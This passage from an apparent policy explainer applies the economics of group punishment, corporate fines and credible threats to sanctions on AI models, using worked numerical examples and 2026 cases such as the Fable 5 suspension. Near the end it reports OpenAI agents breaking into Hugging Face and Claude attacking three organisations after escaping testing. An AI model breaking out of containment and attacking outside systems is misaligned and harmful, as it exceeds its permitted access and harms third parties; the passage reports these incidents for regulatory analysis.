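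They first judge the two methods by fairness. The offence has already happened, and the authority wants the offender to pay a fine that fits it. Society benefits when the offender pays and is worse off for each dollar an innocent person pays.

Suppose that in a group of ten, fining the offender brings society 50 units of benefit, and imposing the same fine on an innocent member does 4 units of harm.

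fine everyone: 50 − 9 × 4 = 14

fine one person at random: (1/10 × 50) − (9/10 × 4) = 1.4

Fining one member at random is exactly a tenth as good as fining all ten, because it reaches the offender one time in ten and an innocent person the other nine. So if fining one random member is worth doing at all, fining all ten is better. If the harm to each innocent member were 6 instead of 4, both results would be negative and the authority should fine nobody.

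A good investigation can make individual punishment better than fining everyone. If an inquiry costs 10 and finds the offender eight times in ten, individual punishment is worth 40 − 0.8 − 10 = 29.2, well above the 14 from fining everyone. If the inquiry succeeds only four times in ten, individual punishment is worth 20 − 2.4 − 10 = 7.6, and fining everyone is better. In the full model the authority also adjusts the size of the fine, but group punishment can still be fairer when detection is poor.

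Deterrence depends on how much a would-be offender expects to pay. If the authority will fine all ten members $10, the offender expects to pay $10. If it will fine one random member $100, he has a one in ten chance of paying, so he again expects to pay $10. The nine innocent members pay a total of $90 under the first method and an average of $90 under the second, since one of them pays the $100 nine times out of ten. Both methods therefore deter equally and, on average, do the same harm to innocent people.

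The random fine works better for putting pressure on the developer than it did for fairness, because the authority can multiply it by ten. Multiplying it doesn't help when the aim is a fine that fits the offence, because the fine would then be ten times too large.

Group punishment can deter as well as individual punishment but never better, and it deters less well once the authority can investigate. Punishing one person chosen at random already deters as well as fining everyone, and the authority will pay for an inquiry only if that works better than choosing at random.

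Miceli and Segerson later qualify this result. If the threat of a fine makes the group hand over the offender along with proof, group punishment becomes more attractive for both fairness and deterrence. Investigators then need to be more accurate for individual punishment to be the better choice. Without proof, the members may hand over someone innocent to save themselves. The offender's attitude to risk also matters, since someone who likes risk may fear a certain $10 fine more than a small chance of a $100 one.

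An authority considering a model-wide sanction usually knows which company made the model, so it can penalize the developer without risk of choosing the wrong company. Penalizing the developer's customers too then only harms innocent people, so on this reasoning the authority should penalize the developer alone.

The comparison with a hidden offender works better when several companies could have caused the harm. If an AI agent leaks medical records, for example, the fault could lie in the model, in a software firm's instructions to it or in a clinic's settings. Threatening all three organisations might persuade them to share their records of what happened. Miceli describes *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 Californian case in which the court let a patient injured during an operation claim from several health workers, who presumably knew which of them was at fault. But the thousands of other businesses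 using the same model know nothing about the leak, so taking the model away from them wouldn't help find the cause.

### Authorities that discount the harm to innocent people

Dillbary and Miceli let the authority choose how many people to punish. In their main example, one of 200 protesters has done $500 of damage to a shop. If the authority ignores the harm to innocent people and fines cost nothing to impose, it has no reason to investigate. It can fine all 200 protesters $500 each, 50 random protesters $2,000 each, or one random protester $100,000. All three options deter equally because each protester's expected fine is $500.

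But few protesters could pay $100,000. The less each person can pay, the more people the authority has to fine to keep the same level of deterrence. If it also counts the harm to innocent people, it should punish fewer people more heavily, until only one suspect is left or it can't raise the penalty further.

Dillbary and Miceli say they are explaining group punishment, not recommending it. They argue that authorities often treat the harm it does as close to zero. Police checkpoints delay and sometimes humiliate drivers who have done nothing wrong, but the US Supreme Court has repeatedly called this burden negligible because each stop is short. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit did not weigh contractors' losses when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation.

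### Why a heavier penalty may not produce more care

Fining a company often hurts innocent people too. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, argues that moderate fines don't deter companies and that severe ones harm people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders, which he calls the overspill problem.

He also describes a "deterrence trap". If a crime would earn a company $1 million and the chance of being caught is 8 percent, the fine has to be at least $12.5 million to make the crime unprofitable. A company worth $10 million can't pay that, so no fine can deter it.

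If a ban on its only model would already bankrupt a start-up, its customers' claims can't make the start-up lose any more. Outsiders' losses can therefore add to the pressure only on a developer that would survive the ban, as Anthropic did when it lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

A penalty on the company may also fail to influence the person who makes the decision. Coffee imagines a middle manager who sees a 40 percent risk that the authorities will catch the company, and a 50 percent risk of losing his job if he obeys the law and misses a profit target. Breaking the law may be in his interest even if it is against the company's. Coffee thought most corporate crime began with middle managers. Senior executives probably decide when to release a major AI model, so his argument may apply better to the staff who run safety tests under a deadline.

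Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of ruin can make a company less careful than a smaller penalty would. Their example is a firm worth 100 with two employees, each of whom will commit fraud unless the firm stops them. The authorities detect every fraud. Moderate monitoring has a 20 percent chance of stopping each fraud, and extensive monitoring has a 50 percent chance.

| Rule | Expected penalty, moderate monitoring | Expected penalty, extensive monitoring | Saved by extensive monitoring |
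|---|---|---|---|
| Any fraud destroys the firm | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Each fraud brings a fine of 50 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Only two frauds destroy the firm | 64 | 25 | 39 |

If extensive monitoring costs 25 more than moderate monitoring, the firm will pay for it under the second and third rules but not under the first. Stopping one of two frauds saves the firm 50 when it pays for each fraud separately, but nothing if the other fraud destroys the firm anyway.

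Hamdani and Klement accept that the threat of ruin can deter well when a firm can prevent nearly all misconduct, or when the authorities detect little of it. The threat works worst in large organisations where some misconduct is almost inevitable.

A widely used AI model is in a similar position to those organisations. Suppose, as an invented example, that people make 1,000 independent attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model, each with a 1 percent chance of success. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If the developer halves the success rate, the chance of at least one success is still above 99 percent. A developer that faces a ban after any single failure gains almost nothing from this improvement, while one that pays a fine for each failure halves its expected fines. A ban becomes a strong incentive only when near-perfect safeguards are achievable. At a success rate of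 0.01 percent, for example, the chance of at least one failure drops to about 10 percent.

A temporary ban on one model won't ruin a developer that sells several, but it has the same weakness as a ruinous penalty if the authority imposes the same ban for one failure as for fifty. Customers' losses make such a ban more expensive without giving the developer any more credit for the failures it prevented.

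### A formula for the pressure

The effect of outsiders' losses depends on how much of them comes back to the developer and how much less likely they make the sanction. The following formula, which is this reference's own, combines the two:

pressure = q × (L + sT)

Here q is the chance that the developer suffers the sanction if its model misbehaves. It reflects both whether the authority finds out and whether it acts. L is the developer's direct loss, T is the outsiders' losses, and s is the pass-through, the share of T that returns to the developer. An authority may hesitate to impose a sanction that hurts many outsiders, so q can fall as T grows.

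In the example below, L is 100 throughout. Taking care costs the developer 30 and cuts the chance of misconduct from 0.5 to 0.1, so on average it saves the developer 0.4 times the pressure.

| Outsiders' losses (T) | Chance of sanction (q) | Pass-through (s) | Pressure | Saved by taking care | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | – | 90 | 36 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 66 | 26.4 | No |
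| 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 120 | 48 | Yes |

When only 5 percent of the outsiders' losses are passed back to the developer, its loss rises from 100 to 110, but the sanction becomes a third less likely. The developer stops taking care because so many other people would suffer from the ban. When half of those losses are passed back, the developer's loss doubles, which more than makes up for the lower chance of a sanction.

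Outsiders' losses therefore add to the pressure only if they increase the developer's loss by a larger factor than they reduce the chance of a sanction. Writing q₀ for the chance without any outsiders' losses and q₁ for the chance with them, the condition is:

s > (L / T) × (q₀ / q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives (100 / 200) × (0.9 / 0.6 − 1) = 0.25. If the pass-through is below 25 percent, the outsiders' losses weaken the pressure on the developer. The developer still takes care as long as the pressure is above 75, which requires a pass-through of more than 12.5 percent. Between 12.5 and 25 percent, the weaker pressure therefore doesn't change the developer's decision.

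For a small increase in T, the condition is sq > −q′(L + sT), where q′ is the change in q for each extra unit of outsiders' losses. The left side is the extra loss the developer expects to bear, and the right side is the loss it expects to avoid because the sanction has become less likely.

This second condition gets harder to meet as T grows. Suppose q starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.15 for every extra 100 of outsiders' losses, and half of those losses come back to the developer. Pressure rises from 90 to a peak of 120 when T is 200, falls back to 90 when T is 400, and reaches zero when T is 600, because the authority then never acts. Even a high pass-through puts no pressure on a developer if so many people depend on its model that the authority won't ban it.

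An authority that ignored the outsiders would keep q at 0.9. With T at 200 and a pass-through of 5 percent, pressure would be 99 instead of 66. The developer would take care, but outsiders would lose 200 each time the authority imposed the sanction, and the prospect of that loss would add 9 to the pressure. A fine of 10 on top of the direct loss would add the same 9 without harming outsiders.

The example keeps L fixed to isolate the effect of T, but in practice L and T often rise together, because a model with more customers usually earns more. If L were 150 in the second case, pressure would be 96 despite the low pass-through. So the developer of a popular model isn't necessarily under less pressure than the developer of an obscure one.

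High pressure also isn't enough if care makes little difference to the outcome. In the example with 1,000 attempts, halving the success rate lowered the chance of at least one failure by less than one percentage point. Even at a pressure of 120, that improvement is worth less than 1 to the developer.

The formula also omits customers who leave even though the sanction didn't harm them, as Anthropic feared some would after the Pentagon's designation. The developer loses their business, and that loss has to be added separately.

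### What decides how much of the loss comes back

Losses can return to the developer as payments or lost business. A refund moves part of the loss from the customer to the developer. A cancelled contract costs the developer money without compensating the customer, and the developer can lose more than the customer did. For example, a company that lost $5,000 during a suspension might cancel a contract that would have earned the developer $50,000, a pass-through of ten.

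Payments are usually small because developers limit their liability, as Anthropic did in the suspension clause of its commercial terms. Dependent users can also claim little, since a refund of a month's subscription does not reflect what losing a companion meant to them. The developer therefore bears much of the loss only if customers leave.

Whether customers leave the developer depends on what other models they can use. In June 2026, many of Fable 5's customers could move to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic kept their business. If a rival sells an equally good model, customers can leave more easily, and they also lose less because they can keep working.

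Good alternatives from rivals can therefore increase the pressure while reducing the harm. Suppose they cut outsiders' losses from 200 to 80 but raise the pass-through from 5 to 50 percent. If q falls with T at the same rate as before, it is now 0.78, and the pressure rises from 66 to about 109 (0.78 × 140). If outsiders' losses are large because customers have nowhere else to go, little of them is likely to reach the developer as lost business.

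Users attached to GPT-4o are an extreme case because nobody else offered it in a chat app with the same personality and memories, so leaving OpenAI would not have given them back what they had lost. OpenAI at first restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the distress of those who missed it most may have earned the company money by leading some of them to subscribe.

The cost of switching models discourages customers from leaving during a short suspension, but it also discourages those who leave from coming back. In the earlier example, waiting cost the company no more than moving for up to 14 days, so a developer that restored its model within two weeks would keep that customer. In a longer suspension, the company would do better to adapt its product to another model. If it chose a rival's, it would have little reason to pay for a second move when the old model returned. Pass-through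 can therefore rise sharply once a suspension lasts long enough for customers to switch to rivals.

Customers' losses add to the pressure on the developer only if customers also hold it responsible. After the June order, Legion sued the government, not Anthropic, and the Pentagon dispute won Anthropic new users. If a sanction brings in more business than it drives away, the pass-through can be negative. OpenAI, by contrast, made the decision to withdraw GPT-4o itself, and protesters directed their demands at the company.

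An authority that publishes its reasons can influence whether outsiders' losses add to the pressure on the developer. After the Fable 5 order, customers heard mostly Anthropic's account, because the government was slow to explain its concern publicly. Evidence of a serious flaw might have persuaded more of them that Anthropic had sold them an unsafe product.

Nobody has measured and published the pass-through for a model-wide sanction, meaning the share of outsiders' losses that comes back to the developer. It was probably very low for the June suspension, because Anthropic owed its business customers little or nothing under its terms, had another model to offer them and brought Fable 5 back in less than three weeks. It could be much higher for a ban that lasted several months, was backed by published evidence and applied to a model with strong rivals.

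## Judging whether the threat will be carried out

An authority decides whether to ban a model only after something has gone wrong. By then a ban can't undo the harm, and businesses that use the model will ask to keep it. A developer that expects the authority to give in has less reason to be careful beforehand.

### A game with two moves

Game theorists treat this as a game with two moves. The developer first decides whether to take care. If its model misbehaves, the authority then decides whether to ban it. Game theorists predict the outcome by working out the authority's decision first, because the developer will choose with the authority's likely response in mind.

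The developer in the earlier example can spend 30 on care, which cuts the chance of misconduct from 0.5 to 0.1, and it would lose 100 if its model were banned. Suppose a ban is worth 40 to the authority because it stops further harm and calms the public. The ban also angers voters and businesses that lose the model, which the authority counts as a loss of 60. Banning would leave the authority 20 worse off than doing nothing, so it does nothing. The developer foresees this and doesn't spend the 30.

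The authority would have done better if it could have committed in advance to carrying out its threat. A developer certain that the ban would be enforced would have spent 30 on care to avoid an expected loss of 40, and the authority would seldom have had to ban anything.

A developer has to guess how likely the authority is to ban the model after misconduct. If it puts that chance at p, care saves it 40p on average, so care is worth its cost of 30 only if p is above 75 percent. A developer that thinks a ban is only slightly more likely than not will still take the risk.

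The 60 covers only the losses the authority cares about, so a national government may find it easy to carry out a ban that mostly hurts foreigners. The June 2026 order named only foreign nationals, although in practice Americans lost access too.

### Why a costly ban can still pay

The authority may choose the ban after all if other developers are watching. Suppose each case of misconduct does the public 25 units of harm, and each ban does 20. If the authority lets the first case pass, later developers take no care, and each new model has a 0.5 chance of misconduct. The average harm per new model is then 12.5 (0.5 × 25). If the authority bans the first model and later developers believe it would do so again, they take care, and the chance of misconduct is 0.1. The average harm per new model, including the harm from another ban, is then 4.5 (0.1 × (25 + 20)).

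The ban therefore saves 8 for each later model and makes up for the initial loss after three of them. A minister who expects to leave office before then has less reason to impose it, since the complaints come now and a successor gets the benefit.

Developers also have to draw the right conclusion from the ban. If the ban looks like a feud between a government and one company, they may decide that they need better relations with the government rather than safer models.

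### Punishments that both sides want to end

A ban that the authority has imposed can still end early. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied threats that hurt the punisher as well as the offender. One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

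| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The players repeat the game indefinitely. They might deter cheating by threatening that if either cheats, both will cheat forever, which would give each of them 0 a round instead of 2. By the usual test this threat is credible, because a player who backs out alone, cooperating while the other cheats, gets −1 instead of 0.

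But the two players can talk, and after the first cheating both would be better off if they forgot about it and went back to 2 a round. A player who expects them to agree to this has no reason to fear the threat. Farrell and Maskin therefore set a stricter test. They call a plan "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it never puts the players on a course when both would prefer another course in the same plan.

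Some punishments pass this test. Suppose the cheat has to cooperate for one round while the other player cheats, after which both cooperate again. The cheat gets −1 in that round instead of 2, and this loss of 3 outweighs the 1 he gained by cheating, unless he cares very little about the future. If he refuses, the punishment starts again. The other player gets 3 instead of 2 during the punishment, so she has no reason to let him off.

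A model-wide ban is closer to the kind of threat that isn't credible, because both sides gain by ending it early. Suppose an authority announces a 12-week ban, under which the developer loses 10 a week and the authority loses 2. After two weeks, ending the ban would spare the developer a further loss of 100 and the authority a further loss of 20. If the developer expects them to agree to end it then, it expects to lose 20 from the ban, not 120.

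The comparison is limited because Farrell and Maskin's model has only two players. A ban also affects customers and rival developers, and the rivals may lobby to keep it in place. Some bans are also meant to last only until the developer fixes a flaw, so lifting one after the repair does not mean backing down.

Economists haven't settled on one definition of a renegotiation-proof threat either. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the problem a longstanding challenge. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and fixed the proof under slightly stricter conditions. The prisoner's dilemma example doesn't depend on that proof and is simple enough to check by hand.

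### The fall of Arthur Andersen

Prosecutors face a similar choice when they decide whether to charge a company. The best-known precedent is Arthur Andersen, one of the "Big 5" accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) reports that Andersen's Enron team began destroying documents on 23 October 2001, six days after the Securities and Exchange Commission told Enron it had opened an inquiry. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice.

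Andersen argued that a charge would destroy the firm and punish thousands of employees who had never done work for Enron. Hundreds of them demonstrated outside the courthouse. Their fear was reasonable, because a conviction would bar Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, and the SEC wouldn't promise one.

The prosecutors went ahead anyway, and Brickey thinks Andersen's record helps to explain why. In June 2001 the firm had paid a $7 million fine to settle SEC fraud charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management. By the time the SEC announced its sanctions, Andersen had promoted one of the partners being suspended to a job that included finding ways to limit the firm's exposure to lawsuits. After that, another settlement was unlikely to deter the firm.

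A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. By the end of August the firm had closed its public auditing practice, and its US workforce had fallen from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. That drop counts jobs lost at Andersen, not people who stayed unemployed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 (*Significant Meaninglessness*), when there was hardly any firm left to benefit. O'Connell and Patry (2009), in *Andersen v. U.S*, explain that the court did so because the jury instructions had misstated the law.

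The conviction was only one cause of the collapse. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors, later wrote that clients had begun to leave before the indictment and that Andersen also faced potentially crippling civil claims over Enron. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes his book at length.

Buell writes that the Justice Department offered Andersen a deferred prosecution agreement both before and after the indictment, but that Andersen refused and insisted that the department clear it of wrongdoing. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off on a case while the company meets certain conditions, such as reforming its internal controls. Brickey writes that Andersen itself tried to persuade the department to accept such an agreement. Both accounts could be true if the two sides wanted different terms. If Buell is right, Andersen may have gambled that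 prosecutors would never risk so many innocent people's jobs.

Corporate defence lawyers used Andersen's collapse to argue that prosecutors should rarely charge companies, and the Justice Department came to rely heavily on settlements. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argues that this deters companies only weakly, because they can absorb the penalties as a cost of doing business and even record fines seldom move their share prices.

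### Whether conviction destroys companies

Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined publicly traded companies convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. The case for settlements rests partly on the belief that a conviction would cause a company to fail.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from a draft of Markoff's paper. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still in business, on the same stock exchange and under the same name. Another 11 had merged with other companies or sold themselves on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff found that their convictions hadn't caused the failures.

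Andersen was convicted within the period but isn't in the sample because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares. Markoff's count also leaves out companies that collapsed after an indictment but before a verdict. More importantly, prosecutors chose whom to charge. If they offered settlements to the companies most likely to collapse, the ones they convicted were less likely to fail than average. Even without that selection, finding no such failures among 51 companies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

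Markoff accepts that some companies are at special risk, and he would keep deferred prosecution for cases where a conviction would threaten a company's core business. Andersen's business was vouching for other companies' accounts, so it could hardly survive a conviction for destroying evidence. The oil company BP and the engineering company Siemens survived criminal cases.

Markoff's test suggests that banning one model would rarely destroy a developer that sells several. But he checked whether the convicted companies survived and didn't measure their customers' losses. An authority that hesitates to ban an AI model is often worried about the customers, and his data can't show whether that worry is exaggerated.

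### Three AI episodes that look like retreats

OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, within days of user protests and before it had time to change much about GPT-5. This is the clearest case of users' losses leading to a reversal. But OpenAI wasn't punishing anyone, so it had no reputation for toughness to lose. It also kept the cost down by restoring the model only for paying subscribers.

Six months later OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT despite an even larger protest. The protests seem to have delayed the withdrawal without preventing it.

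The suspension of Fable 5 is harder to interpret. Two days after the June 2026 order, 54 security specialists and companies signed a letter asking the government to lift it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that the letter soon had 126 signatures. The signatories wrote that the order took the best tools away from defenders. They added that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding security flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do similar work.

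Those two claims are in tension. If other models are nearly as good, the ban does little to stop attackers, but it also harms defenders less. The letter is therefore better evidence that the ban was pointless than that its collateral harm was unbearable.

Anthropic's technical staff were due to meet Commerce Department officials on 15 June (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). When the government first relaxed the order on 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*). This fits the view that officials were worried about defenders. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic had first released Mythos to a select group, so the government may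 simply have copied that cautious rollout.

The government also got commitments from Anthropic in exchange for lifting the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed them in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and report malicious activity. MeriTalk adds that Anthropic promised to let the government test models before release. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei had earlier resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

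CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports Lutnick's public statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and strengthen American leadership in AI. The statement didn't mention the protests. The outcome looks more like a settlement than a surrender, much like the agreements prosecutors favoured after Andersen. Complaints from defenders and businesses probably made officials keener to settle, but no public evidence shows that officials would have kept the ban without those complaints.

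The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, which suggests that it couldn't replace Claude quickly. Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply the model without restrictions, which he would have had little reason to do if the Pentagon could easily have switched to another supplier.

The Pentagon didn't retreat. The 180 days let it spread out the cost of switching, while Anthropic would still lose the business at the end. Pentagon officials kept negotiating after the formal designation, but the department didn't withdraw it, and the government continued to defend it in court. The ban became narrower because a judge in California struck down the wider measures on legal grounds.

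Of the three, only OpenAI clearly reversed a decision because of what users lost, and it was not imposing a sanction. The two government cases are weaker evidence that collateral harm makes an authority back down. They also leave out bans that officials considered but never announced because the harm looked too great, and those would be the most successful cases of protection.

### Making a model hard to replace

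If collateral cost does discourage bans, a developer has a reason to increase it. Suppose the authority gains 40 from a ban, as before, but loses only 30 from the complaints, so it will carry out its threat. The developer's best response is then to take care, which costs it 40 on average, with 30 spent on care and 10 from the 0.1 chance of losing 100.

Now suppose the developer can spend 5 on making its model harder for customers to leave, perhaps by storing their data in a form no rival can read. This raises the cost of complaints to 60, so the authority no longer bans the model. The developer can then stop taking care, which cuts its total cost from 40 to 5 and makes misconduct five times as likely.

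It would be hard to prove that a developer did this for protection, because making customers reluctant to leave is also good business. A companion app that remembers two years of conversations keeps its subscribers whether or not anyone is thinking about bans. The early return of Mythos 5 shows that important customers can help a developer get part of its business back sooner. But Anthropic had restricted that model to selected partners for security reasons, and there is no sign that it chose them for protection.

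A ban can also make the next one harder to impose. Andersen's collapse left the largest companies with four big accounting firms to choose from. If an authority permanently bans one of the few leading AI models, its customers will move to the others, making each of those harder to ban.

Customers can counter this by keeping a second supplier. Lockheed Martin avoided depending on a single AI vendor before the June suspension, which gave other companies a reason to do the same. Alternatives were available. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu was filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model.

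There is little evidence that many businesses changed how they buy AI after June. Other models are on the market, but that doesn't mean a company has signed a second contract, and a second contract is of limited use if nobody has tested the other model on the company's own work. If companies prepare properly, they will lose less in the next ban, and the authority will find it easier to impose one.

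An authority can also act before customers depend on a model, as the US government did with Fable 5. Delaying a launch disappoints people but doesn't break anything they already use. Testing models before release, as Anthropic has now agreed to allow, should therefore make the government's threats easier to believe, at least for flaws that show up in the tests.

If a developer makes its model indispensable, the government may try to dictate how the model is run instead of banning it. The Pentagon responded to its reliance on Claude by threatening to take control of the terms on which Anthropic supplied it.

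### Being believed the next time

Heavy collateral harm may discourage an authority from acting, but it also makes an authority that does act more convincing. Buell makes this argument about Andersen. He writes that if a company refuses a settlement and prosecutors still won't charge it, corporations face "no credible risk" of criminal liability.

Suppose a developer thinks an authority is equally likely to be firm or cautious. A firm authority always bans a model after misconduct, and a cautious one does so one time in five. The developer therefore sees a 60 percent chance of a ban after misconduct, and it doesn't take care because care is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 75 percent. Then the authority bans another company's model. A firm authority was five times as likely to do that, so the developer now thinks there is an 83 percent chance that the authority is firm. It raises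 its estimate of the chance of a ban after its own misconduct to about 87 percent and starts taking care.

If the ban had involved so much collateral damage that a cautious authority would impose it only one time in twenty, an observer who saw it imposed would have been about 95 percent sure that the authority was not cautious. On this reasoning, the authority's next threat is more credible when its first ban involved more collateral damage.

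OpenAI's behaviour in June 2026 is consistent with this. While Anthropic's models were still under restrictions, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, the Straits Times reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic had resisted a voluntary request before the order. By the time OpenAI agreed to one, it had seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market. This may have influenced its decision, though the companies differ in many other ways and OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

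Prosecuting Andersen may have made later threats to indict large companies less credible. The case showed that prosecutors would accept enormous collateral damage, but many people blamed them for the lost jobs, and the Justice Department became more reluctant to charge large companies for fear of similar consequences. The memory of Andersen may still have helped prosecutors in negotiations, since a company that believes an indictment could destroy it will accept harsher terms to avoid one.

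The Fable 5 order gave developers reason to believe that the US government would act within days of a launch. Because the order ended after less than three weeks, they also had reason to expect that a developer willing to negotiate would soon get its model back. But Bove thought the risk of another shutdown could interfere with Anthropic's plans to list its shares.

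## Choosing a sanction that puts more of the cost on the developer

An immediate total ban usually harms outsiders more than any other measure does, so the developer has reason to doubt that the authority will impose it. A measure that harms customers less can therefore put more pressure on the developer, provided the developer can't avoid its own losses.

### Seven measures

| Measure | What the developer loses | What outsiders lose | Main weakness |
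|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The amount of the fine | Little | The model keeps running |
| Hold before release | Income from the new model, and ground to rivals | The benefit of having it sooner | It comes too late for flaws found after launch |
| Throttling one capability | Engineering time and some sales | That capability, and harmless requests caught by mistake | The developer may hardly notice the cost |
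| Withdrawal with notice | The model's margin after the notice period | The cost of switching | Any danger continues in the meantime |
| Continued access for existing users | New sales, and the cost of running an old model | Little at first | Existing users stay exposed |
| Compulsory refunds or compensation | Part of its customers' losses | Whatever the payments don't cover | Losses are hard to prove |
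| Immediate total ban | The model's margin from the first day | Interrupted work, plus the cost of switching | The authority may not dare to impose it |

An authority can combine these measures. For example, a fine leaves a dangerous model running, so the authority might also order the developer to throttle the capability that caused the trouble.

### Putting numbers on the choice

In the earlier example, a sudden ban cost the developer 100 directly and outsiders 200. With a 0.6 chance of a ban and a pass-through of 5 percent, the pressure on the developer was 66, but it needed to be above 75 to make the developer take care.

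Now suppose the authority gives customers notice. Their losses fall to 50, and because fewer of them complain, the chance of a sanction rises to 0.8:

pressure = 0.8 × (100 + 0.05 × 50) = 82

If the law also makes the developer pay for half of its customers' losses, the pressure rises to 100. A fine of 100 takes nothing away from customers, so the authority might impose it nine times in ten, for an expected fine of 90.

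| Measure | Outsiders' losses | Chance of sanction | Pass-through | Pressure | Loss left with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden ban | 200 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 66 | 190 |
| Sudden ban, half compensated | 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 120 | 100 |
| Notice | 50 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 82 | 47.5 |
| Notice, half compensated | 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 |
| Fine of 100 | 0 | 0.9 | – | 90 | 0 |

In the last column, all the pass-through is counted as payments to customers. If some of it is lost business instead, outsiders bear more of the loss.

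The sudden ban with compensation puts the most pressure on the developer, but a fine of about 133 would match it without harming any customers. Since 75 is enough to make this developer take care, the fine of 100 is already large enough.

This ranking depends mostly on the chances of a sanction, which are invented. If giving notice left the chance at 60 percent, the pressure on the developer would be 61.5, slightly less than under the sudden ban. The chance has to rise above about 64 percent for notice to put more pressure on the developer than the ban does, and above about 73 percent for the developer to take care.

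The example also assumes that notice doesn't reduce the developer's direct loss. In practice, during the notice period the developer keeps earning and can move customers to its other models. If that cut its direct loss from 100 to 80, the pressure would be back at 66.

The result for the fine assumes that the developer pays it. A court in Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI. If courts annulled more than one fine in six, the pressure in the example would fall below 75. A fine would put even less pressure on a developer that didn't have the money to pay it.

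### The EU's powers and their first use

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Three percent of the $33.1 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. That is a large sum even for a company of its size, and more than the hundreds of millions that its finance chief thought a narrow Pentagon ban would put at risk. A start-up with annual revenue of €30 million could lose half of it.

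EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately. A measure has to suit its purpose, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. If a model gives dangerous answers on one subject, the Commission would probably have to explain why blocking that subject wasn't enough before it withdrew the whole model. Customers' losses are most relevant to the third test, as part of the burden.

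So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

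In October the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about intrusions by their AI agents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, since the agents were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

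By December the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company had received a fine or a market restriction over the intrusions.

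Bloomberg added that the proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of targeting American companies. A fine spares customers, but it can still cause political trouble for the authority. The 0.9 chance in the example may therefore be too high for a European fine on an American developer.

### Holding a model back

A hold before release does little harm to outsiders because nobody has yet built a product or a routine around the model. OpenAI's holds in 2026 give some idea of how much they harm a developer, although the company imposed them on itself.

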